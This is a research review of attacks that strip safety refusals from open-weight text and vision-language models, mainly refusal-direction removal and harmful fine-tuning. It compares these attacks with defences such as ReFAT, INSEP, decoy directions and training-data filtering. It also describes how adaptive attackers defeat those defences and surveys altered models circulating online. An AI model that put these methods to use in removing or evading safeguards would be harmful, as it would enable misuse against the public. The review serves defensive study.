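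Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and most of these failed too. Four left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet average harmfulness after attacks stayed at 0.70 or above. TAR lowered the average harmfulness for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

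Some defences helped against a much weaker attack that used little training and only 2% harmful data. Once tuned, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or higher with every version of the two defences that the researchers tuned. Booster may be useful where harmful examples are rare, as in accidental damage, but an attacker with the weights can choose how much harmful data to use.

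Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, likewise conclude that people can easily undo defences designed to resist tampering. Developers often report better results for their defences than independent testers find. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but in outside tests the best withstood several hundred.

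A different approach is to protect the model during fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues estimate the risk of each batch of training examples and hold the model closer to its original behaviour when the risk is high. With this method, attacks on their five models succeeded 2% to 9% of the time, compared with about 97% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful data. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could use it to protect its models, but someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave it out.

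### The quality of the harmful answers

A model that no longer refuses may still give poor answers. *TamperBench* partly accounts for this, since StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, but a convincing answer can be wrong.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) gives some idea of how often models help when they don't refuse. Abliteration is a popular name for removing refusals from a model's activations or weights. Among responses from altered text models that one classifier did not count as refusals, that classifier judged 55.8% harmful and a second classifier judged 75.1% harmful. The second classifier judged 16.8% of all the altered models' responses to be neither refusals nor harmful. General ability changed by −4.2 to +0.9 percentage points across 42 altered models, some of which the researchers had modified by a method other than direction removal.

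Halloran compared direction removal with fine-tuning on tasks where the model had to achieve something harmful. In one set of tests, the altered models wrote jailbreaks against two other models. Direction removal made all six models better at this against both targets, while fine-tuning made them worse in half of the 12 tests. Against a Llama target, for example, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B succeeded 67.5% of the time in its original form, 49.5% after fine-tuning and 77.5% after direction removal. The same model still refused 70.6% of harmful requests after direction removal, so a refusal rate can be a poor guide to how much harmful help a model gives.

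Fine-tuning worked better than direction removal with one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Against the Llama target, this model succeeded 64.6% of the time after fine-tuning and 60.6% after direction removal. Against the other target, a Qwen model, the rates were 78.0% and 46.2%.

The results on requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to interpret. Direction removal led to more help than fine-tuning in all six models, but some of the original models already helped with almost every request. The unaltered Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.4% of the general harmful requests but assisted with 98.1% of the cyberattack requests, so removing refusals could hardly raise that figure. The judge was also an AI model rather than a security expert.

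On balance, direction removal produced more capable harmful assistants than fine-tuning did in Halloran's text models. A fairer comparison would use fine-tuned models chosen as carefully as those in *TamperBench*, but neither study compares such models with ones whose refusal direction was removed.

### Releasing knowledge and teaching it

Direction removal and fine-tuning can both unlock knowledge already stored in a model. With suitable examples, fine-tuning can also add new facts or skills, which direction removal cannot do because it only deletes a signal.

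Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how dangerous a model is by multiplying two numbers:

E = A × C

*A* is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which models rarely refuse, about subjects such as hazardous biology. *C* is the share of dangerous requests it answers. A model with an accuracy of 0.85 that answers 5% of dangerous requests has an *E* of about 0.04. If it begins to answer 95% of them, *E* rises to about 0.81, although the model has learned nothing new. For a smaller model with an accuracy of 0.55, answering 95% would raise *E* to only 0.52. This explains the researchers' finding that removing safeguards matters more in larger models.

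In their experiments on text models, both routes greatly increased *C* and left *A* almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples therefore worked mainly by release, as direction removal did. The estimate is rough, because a model that can answer multiple-choice questions about a subject may not be able to guide someone through a dangerous project.

In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) examined what else changes when someone removes a model's safety behaviour. They gave small text models from the Qwen2.5 family legitimate computer security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, along with ordinary questions and some unsafe requests. The table shows averages for three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

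| Condition | Security score | General score | Unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 0.76 | 10% |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 47% |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 0.72 | 10% |
| LoRA on ordinary questions | 0.50 | 0.88 | 30% |
| LoRA on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.83 | 13% |

Removing one refusal direction made the models much more willing to answer unsafe requests but hardly improved their performance on security tasks. LoRA fine-tuning on security tasks nearly doubled their security score and barely changed how they handled unsafe requests.

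Ending refusals explains at most 0.17 of the rise in the average score on the security tasks, from 0.46 to 0.87. The original models refused 17% of these tasks, so even if the score on each refused task had risen from 0 to 1, the average would have reached only 0.63. The rest of the increase must come from better answers to tasks that the original models had already attempted.

But those answers may not reflect much new skill. Isaac and Gervais scored most tasks with automatic rules that look for expected content, and the LoRA examples could have taught the models what a good answer looks like. On four repair tasks where the researchers ran the code, the original model passed one, and it passed two after either LoRA training or the removal of four refusal directions.

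The figures for unsafe requests rest on ten requests per model, so 47% is about 14 of 30 responses and 10% is 3. This sample is too small to conclude that removing four directions is safer than removing one. An earlier pilot with fewer questions also gave different results for security work, where scores fell in all three Qwen models after one direction was removed.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new material, which removing the refusal direction cannot do. For misuse, this difference matters most when the model lacks dangerous knowledge. If a developer leaves all material on making a certain toxin out of the training data, removing the refusal direction would yield a model that complies with requests about the toxin but has no useful information to give. Fine-tuning could supply the missing material, but the attacker would have to find it first and would then need the model's help less.

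Trying to erase knowledge after training is a weaker safeguard than leaving it out of the training data. Dombrowski and colleagues cite studies in which other researchers recovered supposedly erased knowledge, some by fine-tuning and others by steering. If the knowledge is still in the weights, either method may recover it.

### Fine-tuning attacks on vision-language models

The main study of harmful fine-tuning in VLMs, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026), examines a different kind of damage. Gulati and Raval trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on photographs of faces paired with racist answers to questions about the people shown. They then asked it about unrelated subjects, in writing and with everyday photographs. An AI judge scored each response for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three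 responses to each question.

The original model scored 1.4 on questions with images. After LoRA training on 1,500 harmful examples, it scored 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on text-only questions. The training taught it only to stereotype faces, but it began to give harmful answers about other subjects too.

The gap was wider after training with the smallest LoRA correction, when the model scored 39.1 on questions with images and 1.2 on text-only ones. Someone who ran only the text-only test would have concluded that the training had done almost no harm. The two tests used different questions, so the images may not account for the entire gap, but the gap appeared at every size of correction. Text-only safety tests can therefore badly understate the damage that fine-tuning does to a VLM.

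Small shares of harmful data also had a large effect. When harmful examples made up 10% of the training data, or about 150 examples, the model scored 39.1 on questions with images. The paper reports the same score and margin of error for the smallest LoRA correction with 100% harmful data. The two experiments used different settings, so one of the figures may be a mistake. Either way, the scores rose with the share of harmful data.

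Most of the questions behind these scores were harmless, and the model still gave offensive or harmful replies, so the scores don't measure refusal. Direction removal mainly makes a model answer requests it would have declined, whereas fine-tuning can also cause harmful behavior that appears without any harmful request. This behavior may be a drawback for someone who wants a model to help with crimes, but it adds risk for ordinary users of a model that someone else has fine-tuned.

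Further training on harmless answers reduced the misalignment more than steering the model away from it did, but neither eliminated it. The same methods can therefore partly repair a damaged VLM, though Gulati and Raval tested only one model from one family.

### Direction removal in vision-language models

Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, tried to remove safe behaviour from VLMs without training. They studied requests that are dangerous only when combined with an image. In one example, a person who feels very cold asks for the warmest place to put their hands, and the picture shows a fire.

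Most open VLMs already handle such requests badly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave safe answers to 26.3% of them and LLaVA 1.5 to 13.2%. Both models were therefore first fine-tuned for safety on 1,400 examples, which raised the figures to 69.5% and 73.7%. Fine-tuning is dual-use, like steering, and here a small dataset improved safety.

They then used nine standard methods to compute directions from the safer Qwen model's activations. Most of the directions distinguished dangerous combinations from harmless ones well, in some cases almost perfectly, but removing them did not have the effect seen in text models. Before removal, 76.2% of the model's answers were safe. Removing the usual difference-in-means direction lowered this by 11.7 percentage points, only slightly more than the 10.5 points from removing random directions.

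Three of the methods reduced the share of safe answers by 26 to 45 points, but with each of them, nearly half or more of the answers were no longer coherent. Another method reduced it by 24 points with about 90% of answers still coherent, but had hardly any effect on a version of the model that had received longer safety training.

Lee, Shu and Xiong had more success when they chose a direction for its effect on the model's answers instead of its ability to detect harm. Steering Qwen along this direction left 18.7% of its answers safe, compared with 67.8% for a random direction. 99.6% of its answers remained coherent. In LLaVA, 23.8% of answers were safe with the chosen direction and 64.4% with a random one. The direction also weakened Qwen's response to openly harmful written requests.

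This is stronger evidence than Karamat and colleagues' experiment on the vision encoder, because it includes a random-direction control and a coherence check. It shows that steering can undo safe behaviour in a VLM when the standard form of direction removal does not. But the researchers had added much of that behaviour themselves shortly before, and refusals from a developer's own safety training may respond differently. They also used the same AI model to create the safety examples and to judge the answers. For requests of this kind, an attacker would gain little by using the method on the original models, because they rarely gave safe answers anyway.

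No study has directly compared direction removal with fine-tuning attacks on VLMs. Gulati and Raval used fine-tuning and measured misalignment in replies to ordinary questions. Lee, Shu and Xiong used steering and measured safe answers to requests that combine text and images. The models, questions and scores all differ, so the results cannot be ranked against each other.

The results for text models may not carry over to VLMs. In text models, direction removal usually did less damage to the model's abilities than fine-tuning and was about as effective against refusals. In VLMs, the standard removal method has failed on at least one kind of danger. A direct test of permanent removal in VLMs should therefore also include fine-tuned versions of the same models, with the same limit on how much ability they can lose.

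## Defences against removing the refusal direction

Before releasing a model, developers can train it to refuse without relying on a single direction, add misleading directions, or leave dangerous knowledge out of its training data. Most of the tests described here used text models.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) removed the refusal direction during safety training. Their method, ReFAT, deletes the refusal component from the activations for a harmful request and trains the model to refuse anyway. It leaves the direction in place for harmless requests and trains the model to answer them. Slightly simplified, the loss is

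L = −log p(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − log p(helpful answer | harmless request)

Training changes the activations, so the researchers recomputed the refusal direction during training. A model trained this way has to recognise harmful requests using information in its activations other than this direction.

The table shows how often three models gave harmful answers to 400 harmful requests after the researchers removed the direction. Ordinary refusal training used the same examples but left the direction in place.

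| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Extra safety examples explain some of the improvement, especially in Gemma, but ReFAT did much better than ordinary refusal training in all three models. ReFAT had little effect on general ability, with MMLU scores changing by −0.7 to +0.4 percentage points. After ReFAT, Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless requests that sound alarming, down from 92.4%, but ordinary refusal training caused the same drop.

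Some jailbreaks still worked on the Llama model trained with ReFAT, often by getting it to use Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal direction from more varied requests.

Later tests of ReFAT gave mixed results. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) applied it to five other models. Direction removal then succeeded between 0% and 57.6% of the time, depending on the model. The highest figure was again for a Mistral model, down from 86.3% without ReFAT. The researchers were promoting a rival defence and tried only a few settings for ReFAT, so it may work better than their results suggest. Still, developers can't assume that the original results will carry over to other models.

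### Longer refusals

Most refusals are short and formulaic, which may make them easy to isolate in the activations. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to spread out the refusal signal by teaching models to write longer refusals. Each one gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines the request and explains the ethical reasons. The researchers trained three small text models on 4,289 such refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers.

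| Model | Refusals after removal, original | Refusals after removal, longer refusals | MMLU with longer refusals, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The training lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Removing the direction afterwards lowered the scores of two of the models by about five more points, so an attacker would get a less capable model that still refused most harmful requests. The researchers recomputed the direction on each defended model, choosing the one that reduced refusals most while keeping the answers reasonably coherent. They did not test an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

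The experiment does not show that the length of the refusals protects the models. Abu Shairah and colleagues had no comparison model trained on the same requests with short refusals, and ReFAT's results for Gemma show that ordinary refusal training can help by itself. The experiment's judge also classified answers as safe or unsafe, so an answer that gave the neutral overview without declining could count as a refusal.

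### Hiding the difference between harmful and harmless requests

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, target the calculation that finds the refusal direction. This calculation depends on harmful and harmless requests having different average activations. Their defence, also called INSEP, trains the model to make the two groups overlap along the direction. It measures their separation as

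d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the average refusal components of the harmful and harmless requests, and *v₁* and *v₂* are the variances of the components within each group. If the averages are 2 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.1, *d* is 16.2. If training lowers the harmful average to 0.4, *d* falls to 0.2, and the difference between the averages contains much less information about refusal.

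A model could achieve this by losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To prevent that, the researchers also train it to reproduce its own earlier refusals and helpful answers. It must then base its refusals on something other than the direction an attacker would compute.

After standard direction removal, Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score was 0.80 without INSEP and 0.05 with it. INSEP hardly changed the MMLU score and raised over-refusal from 5.1% to 6.4%. The defence also held when the attacker computed the direction from requests outside the training data, though the researchers add that the training requests must be varied enough to cover those an attacker might use. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to search for directions in ordinary models, but Brugere and colleagues did not test this attack on the defended model.

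### Decoy directions

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal mechanism in place and add a misleading signal. Their defence, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), rewrites a few units that contribute little to the model's normal work. When a request has a large refusal component, these units produce a strong signal at right angles to the refusal direction. Someone who compares harmful and harmless requests then finds a mixture of the two:

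found direction = r + s·d

Here *r* is the real refusal direction and *d* is the decoy, both of length 1, and *s* is the decoy's strength relative to *r*. The cosine similarity between *r* and the direction the attacker finds is 1/√(1 + s²). If the decoy is five times as strong as *r*, the similarity is about 0.2, so the attacker's direction points mostly towards the decoy.

On Llama-3-8B, DDO cut the success rate of standard removal from 85.1% to 1.8%. The rate was below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. The defence takes about two minutes per run on one data-centre processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained alternatives. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.1 to 66.8, and the share of harmless requests that sound alarming but that it still answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. Removing a second direction, computed from harmless requests that the model had wrongly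 refused, raised that share to 99.2%, which shows that direction removal can also help defenders.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases (2026)* describes another defence meant to mislead the attacker. The defence replaces the model's refusal activations with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the model to recognise them. Brugere and colleagues retested it on Qwen2.5-7B and found very low harmfulness after attacks, but only about half of the model's replies were coherent or addressed the question. When one model with this defence was asked to help make a replica document for a prank, it produced a heading and began repeating a document number.

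Their overall score is meant to expose this kind of failure:

score = (1 − harmfulness) × lowest quality measure × share of MMLU score kept

The quality measures are coherence, directness and the share of harmless requests the model doesn't refuse. For Qwen2.5-7B with substitute activations, the score is about 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85 = 0.42, below the undefended model's 0.47. ReFAT also scored below the undefended model on five of the eight models tested, while INSEP scored highest on all eight. INSEP's developers designed both the score and the test, so independent researchers still need to confirm the ranking.

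### Attackers who adapt

Standard removal is a weak test because an attacker can try again. Muhamed and colleagues also tested an automated search over many ways of editing the weights, and they tested an attacker who looks for another direction after each removal. The table shows the success rates on Llama-3-8B. The defences RepBend and Circuit Breakers train the model to represent harmful requests differently.

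| Defence | Standard removal | Automated search | Repeated removal, worst case | Alarming but harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | not given | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

All four defences did well against standard removal, but repeated removal succeeded more than half the time against each. The automated search almost completely defeated ReFAT but hardly ever worked against RepBend. RepBend was much less effective on a Mistral model, where even standard removal succeeded 81.0% of the time.

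An attacker can defeat the defence through repeated removal, but this damages the model. The researchers tested this attack on a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys. After eight rounds, the model scored 5.82 out of 10 on a test of conversation quality, compared with 7.38 for the basic version of DDO before any attack.

Adding decoys helps against an attacker who removes many directions at once, but it makes each decoy easier to overcome. If the total strength of the decoy signal is limited to *B*, the weakest of *k* decoys can be no stronger than *B*/√*k*. If *B* is 10, for example, one decoy can have a strength of 10, or four can each have a strength of 5. In tests, increasing the number of decoy groups from one to four raised the success rate of single-direction removal from 10% to 27%.

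### Fine-tuning a defended model

Muhamed and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their tests because they wanted to defend against the ready-made methods that people with little expertise use. That goal is reasonable, but an attacker who has the weights can switch to fine-tuning.

Brugere and colleagues tested harmful fine-tuning on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. After 100 steps, the undefended model had a harmfulness score of 0.727, and the seven defended versions scored between 0.705 and 0.790. Four of them, including ReFAT, scored higher than the undefended model. INSEP scored 0.717, although it had scored only 0.146 under the most successful direction-removal attack, compared with 0.832 for the undefended model. This was one small model, but *TamperBench* also found that most defences gave little protection against full-strength fine-tuning.

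A defence against direction removal may still be useful if it forces attackers to fine-tune the model instead, which requires harmful examples and often damages the model more. The defence offers less protection once one person has shared a fine-tuned copy.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Data filtering removes dangerous material from a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight language models. Filtering limits the harm an attacker can do after removing refusals, because the model has learned less of the dangerous material.

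In the estimate E = A × C from Dombrowski and colleagues, filtering lowers *A*, the model's accuracy on questions about the dangerous subject. The other defences are meant to keep *C*, the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, close to zero. In the earlier example, a model with an accuracy of 0.85 had an *E* of about 0.81 once it answered 95% of dangerous requests. If it could only guess among four options, its accuracy would be 0.25 and *E* about 0.24. This still overstates the danger, since a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question does not help anyone carry out a project.

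In the November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues conclude that filtering training data seems better at preventing complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. This makes sense because developing a weapon requires specialised knowledge, while writing an insult takes only ordinary language. They add that developers can't be sure of finding every harmful passage in a very large dataset.

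Filtering training data can also remove useful abilities. Strong coding skills help programmers but can also help with cyberattacks, so a developer who filters out everything relevant to attacks may lose customers. The developer also has to choose filtering before training the model, because filtering cannot remove knowledge from a trained model.

An attacker who finds the material that was filtered out of the training data can include it in a prompt, without fine-tuning the model. The model might then explain a dangerous document that it could not have written. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't already have the information.

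### What changes when the model can see

A developer who builds a VLM around a hardened language model may keep some of the protection, especially if they leave the language model's parameters unchanged. Many developers instead train the language model further on images and text. Since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, these developers would need to repeat the safety tests afterwards, and perhaps the hardening too.

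The defence may also work better on written requests than on images. ReFAT's failures in Italian and slang suggest that training on a narrow range of inputs leaves gaps, and photographs differ from written instructions more than Italian or slang does. An attacker could compute a direction from images instead of text. Developers should train on harmful and harmless images, and on pairs of images and text that are dangerous only in combination.

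INSEP's measure of separation would need careful interpretation in a VLM. D'Incà and colleagues found that a refusal direction computed from text barely separated safe images from unsafe ones, even in ordinary VLMs. A low score on images might therefore mean only that the direction detected unsafe images poorly to begin with, not that the model would keep refusing after the direction was removed.

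Hardening the language model also leaves the vision encoder unchanged, so it may not prevent the kind of drop in refusals that Karamat and colleagues produced by steering inside the encoder. This is because the language model can refuse a request over dangerous image content only if the encoder's output still represents that content.

A developer who filters dangerous material out of training data has to check images as well as text. A text filter could delete a dangerous set of instructions but leave a labelled diagram, a scanned page or a video showing the same steps. Checking only the captions is unreliable, because someone may caption a detailed technical drawing "Figure 3" or "my project". Even if the developer filters its own images, the vision encoder may come from another organisation that trained it on unfiltered ones.

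An image filter could also remove a lot of legitimate material, such as diagrams of laboratory equipment from school textbooks or photographs of chemical plants from news reports. A developer would have to test whether the filtered model can still read ordinary scientific figures, because text benchmarks don't measure this.

### Expert assessments

Bengio and colleagues call technical safeguards for open-weight models "immature". They report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge after training. Developers can also suppress concepts such as violence inside a model, but people with the skill to fine-tune it can often undo the change. Bengio and colleagues think recent evidence suggests that filtering training data is more robust.

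The research agenda from the 2026 Singapore meeting on AI safety similarly describes training-data filtering as the hardest safeguard to remove after release. It recommends that developers retrain models for harm before releasing them, to find out how dangerous they could become. By this standard, testing a defence only against direction removal does not cover the worst case. The agenda also calls for more work on society's ability to withstand misuse, since preventive measures will sometimes fail.

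Muhamed and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee that every downloaded copy of an open-weight model will receive a safety update, citing a 2025 paper by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues on open technical problems in managing open-weight risks. The developer can publish an improved version, but attackers can keep using the old one, so the old version's defence has to withstand attacks invented years later.

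### Defences that depend on secrecy

Security engineers generally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that attackers know how a defence works. Muhamed and colleagues partly follow it. They assume that the attacker knows the model contains decoys but has no copy from before the researchers added them. An attacker with that copy could search it for the refusal direction without encountering decoys.

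That assumption may fail for many VLMs, because their developers often build on a language model that is already public. Training on images may change the refusal direction, but the original model could still give an attacker a useful starting point.

A concept map could weaken the defence in a similar way. Decoys interfere with comparisons between harmful and harmless requests, but people can build a map without these comparisons by training a sparse autoencoder on many kinds of input. Brugere and colleagues cite work by Yeo and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to identify and remove learned directions that control refusal in text models. If a map labels such directions correctly, an attacker may be able to use it to find the real signal despite the decoys.

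It is unclear how much a map would help an attacker. Most published VLM maps describe objects and other content, and a map of the original model may not match the defended one. The experiments described here did not test attackers who had a map. A developer who relies on decoys would still have a reason to withhold both the original model and any map of its refusal directions, which would make it harder for outsiders to check the model's safety.

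Other defences depend less on secrecy. ReFAT trains a model to refuse even after someone has removed the refusal direction, although repeated attacks can still succeed. Data filtering requires no secrecy, because knowing a model's directions cannot help an attacker extract knowledge the model never learned.

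## Evidence of misuse outside the laboratory

Researchers have made every kind of open-weight model they tried answer harmful requests, but these laboratory tests don't show how many other people alter models or what they use them for. Two studies have searched public platforms for altered models and the applications that run on them. Neither gives separate figures for VLMs, and most of this evidence concerns text.

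### How many altered models are in circulation

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is a census of models published with their safeguards deliberately removed. It covers Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched the site for 43 telling keywords and 12 that were more ambiguous, including Chinese and Japanese terms. It also reviewed everything published by 15 prolific accounts. Together, these methods found 17,727 repositories, each containing the files for a model or dataset. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 then sorted the repositories by type.

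| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered model | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy of an altered model | 8,164 |
| Merger of an altered model with other models | 547 |
| Malicious dataset | 178 |
| False match | 5,367 |

Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies. Compression stores the parameters less precisely, which lets a model run on an ordinary computer.

The figure of 3,471 may be too high. It counts repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, so a model that someone uploaded twice counts twice. The totals also depend heavily on GPT-5's decisions, because about 30% of the search results were false matches. Nobody checked those decisions by hand, so their error rate is unknown.

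The figure may also be too low, since a keyword search mainly finds models whose makers advertise that they altered them. Someone who alters a model to commit a crime has no need to publish it. The census also leaves out private repositories and other hosting sites, including Chinese ones.

A model that its maker describes as free of safeguards may still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

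Some of the altered models are probably VLMs, because their makers mostly started from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, and recent Gemma and Qwen models take images as well as text. Makers also seem to choose popular models. Models of Chinese origin, mainly Qwen, rose from 1% of new repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed close to half since. Altered versions of any widely used open VLM are therefore likely to appear. It is unclear how well these versions still understand images, because their makers may have tested them only on text, and a compressed copy may lack the vision encoder.

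### The effect of automation

Until November 2025, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of its internal structure or some experience with fine-tuning. Then a free program appeared that automates direction removal. People published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

The number of people or groups making altered models also grew, from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. Those who used the program were more likely to keep publishing them. Just under half published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

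The program does not account for the whole increase. 10a Labs attributes 54% of the new originals in early 2026 to it. If that share held for the whole period after the program's release, people using other methods published about 155 models a month, still well above the earlier 89. Some of those models may also have come from the program, since 21% of all the originals carry no information about how their makers altered them. But the supply of good open models was also growing, which would have produced more altered versions even without automation.

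The census nevertheless shows that direction removal has become a common way to alter models outside research. People most often alter models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which make up 41% of the repositories and run on a laptop or a home graphics card. Most of the laboratory comparisons with fine-tuning used text models of similar size.

### Why deleting one copy does not end availability

Suppose someone publishes an altered model, two other users publish compressed copies of it, and a fourth uploads one of those copies to a different website. If Hugging Face deletes the original, three public copies remain, along with any that people have saved on their own computers. Anyone who has a copy can upload it again.

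The number of copies per model varies widely around the average of 2.4. Other users made about 1,800 compressed copies of one maker's 192 original models, an average of more than nine each. Popular models are the hardest to withdraw because they have the most copies.

An account that had published 936 compressed copies of models on Hugging Face disappeared, along with its models, after 10a Labs had collected its data. The company reports that copies of these models persist elsewhere but does not say how many of the 936 are still available. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found that 33% of the models without safeguards that they had identified on Hugging Face had reached five other major platforms.

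A hosting platform could still make altered models harder to find and run. Many different people make these models, and 61% of their accounts published only one, but three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. Closing those three accounts would therefore affect far more copies than closing three typical makers' accounts. However, some of the accounts that publish compressed copies run automated services that convert mostly ordinary models, so closing them would also remove many legitimate files. Closing accounts would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

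### What people build with altered models

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use an altered model, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing software 16%. The rest included coding tools and sexual role-play applications.

The company classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, and the other 75% as ambiguous. The company had no category for harmless applications, even though someone might reasonably choose an altered model to process court records or medical documents that an ordinary model refuses. The "explicitly malicious" category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that takes advantage of missing safeguards, which need not be criminal. Only nine repositories were dedicated malware generators.

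Most of the applications also seem obscure. Together they had just over 11,600 stars, or about seven each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to remember, so star counts don't show how many people ran the software. The 25% is therefore better evidence of what developers intend than of how much harm their applications cause.

The number of new applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, at about the time a service for downloading and running models matured and several months before the program that automates direction removal appeared. 10a Labs concludes that developers respond more to how easy a model is to run than to how many altered models exist. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, since open models were also improving.

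Lin and colleagues looked more directly for criminal use. They first had to find models without safeguards, which is difficult because many have incomplete descriptions. They therefore mapped how 17,104 models and their associated datasets derive from one another. If a model's description mentions only the dataset used to fine-tune it, and that dataset contains harmful answers, the model probably lacks safeguards. Using a neural network trained on labelled examples, they made this kind of inference across the whole map and identified 11,598 models without safeguards.

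To check the result, the researchers gave a sample of models 55 harmful requests. Models without safeguards answered 69.3% of them, and models with safeguards answered 23.1%. These figures are approximate because they come from a search for refusal phrases, but two AI judges also rated the responses from models without safeguards as far more harmful.

The total of 11,598 is not comparable with the 3,471 in the census because Lin and colleagues included compressed copies and models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is a general-purpose model that the French company Mistral released without any moderation. Many of those downloads were probably for ordinary work, so the study's large download figures are a poor measure of demand for altered models.

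The researchers also searched seven online directories of AI tools and found 52 web services that ran on models without safeguards. These services offered uncensored chat, sexual role-play, hacking help and malicious code. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. A further 229 applications on GitHub mainly offered uncensored chat. The researchers report that people have used models without safeguards to produce hateful and violent material, malicious code and sexual content, some of it involving children.

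They also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced members were showing newcomers how to build their own alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. This is good evidence that people with criminal aims want these models and help one another use them. It doesn't show how many crimes they committed, or whether the models let them do anything they couldn't have done otherwise. That would require evidence from victims, police investigations or the users themselves.

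### Whether refusals hold misuse back

Removing refusals only makes a difference if the original model would have refused. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ten unmodified models refuse to work on software vulnerabilities. Each model received three separate tasks for each of 430 vulnerabilities, or 1,290 tasks in total: find and explain the flaw, build a demonstration that triggers it, and turn it into a working attack.

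The three open-weight models themselves refused only five of 3,870 tasks. All five refusals came from a DeepSeek model, and GLM-5.3 refused nothing. Another ten tasks given to a Xiaomi model were refused by a filter run by the company hosting it, which someone running the model on their own computer would not have encountered.

Five of the seven closed models refused every demonstration and every attack, including 157 demonstrations that security experts had rated as lower-risk. But only 28 of the 5,614 refusals (0.5%) came from the models themselves. The rest came from the companies' filters or from a switch to another model.

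A filter often stopped a task before the model could respond, so those 28 refusals do not show that the closed models were willing to help. With GPT-6 Astra, a filter stopped the task immediately in nearly every case. Claude Opus 4.8 worked through an average of about 247,000 tokens before a filter intervened, so the model itself had not declined up to that point. For both models, the filters' protection would disappear if the weights became public, even if nobody removed a direction.

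The open models also succeeded 59.3% to 63.6% of the time on the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check automatically. Two closed models succeeded 21.6% and 41.4% of the time, and the five that had refused all such tasks never succeeded.

The models attempted each task only once, in an isolated test environment, and most tasks involved flaws that were already public. The models may have treated the tasks as legitimate security work and might refuse more often if a user named a real victim. Still, the results suggest that for this kind of request, removing refusals from these three models would give an attacker almost no additional help.

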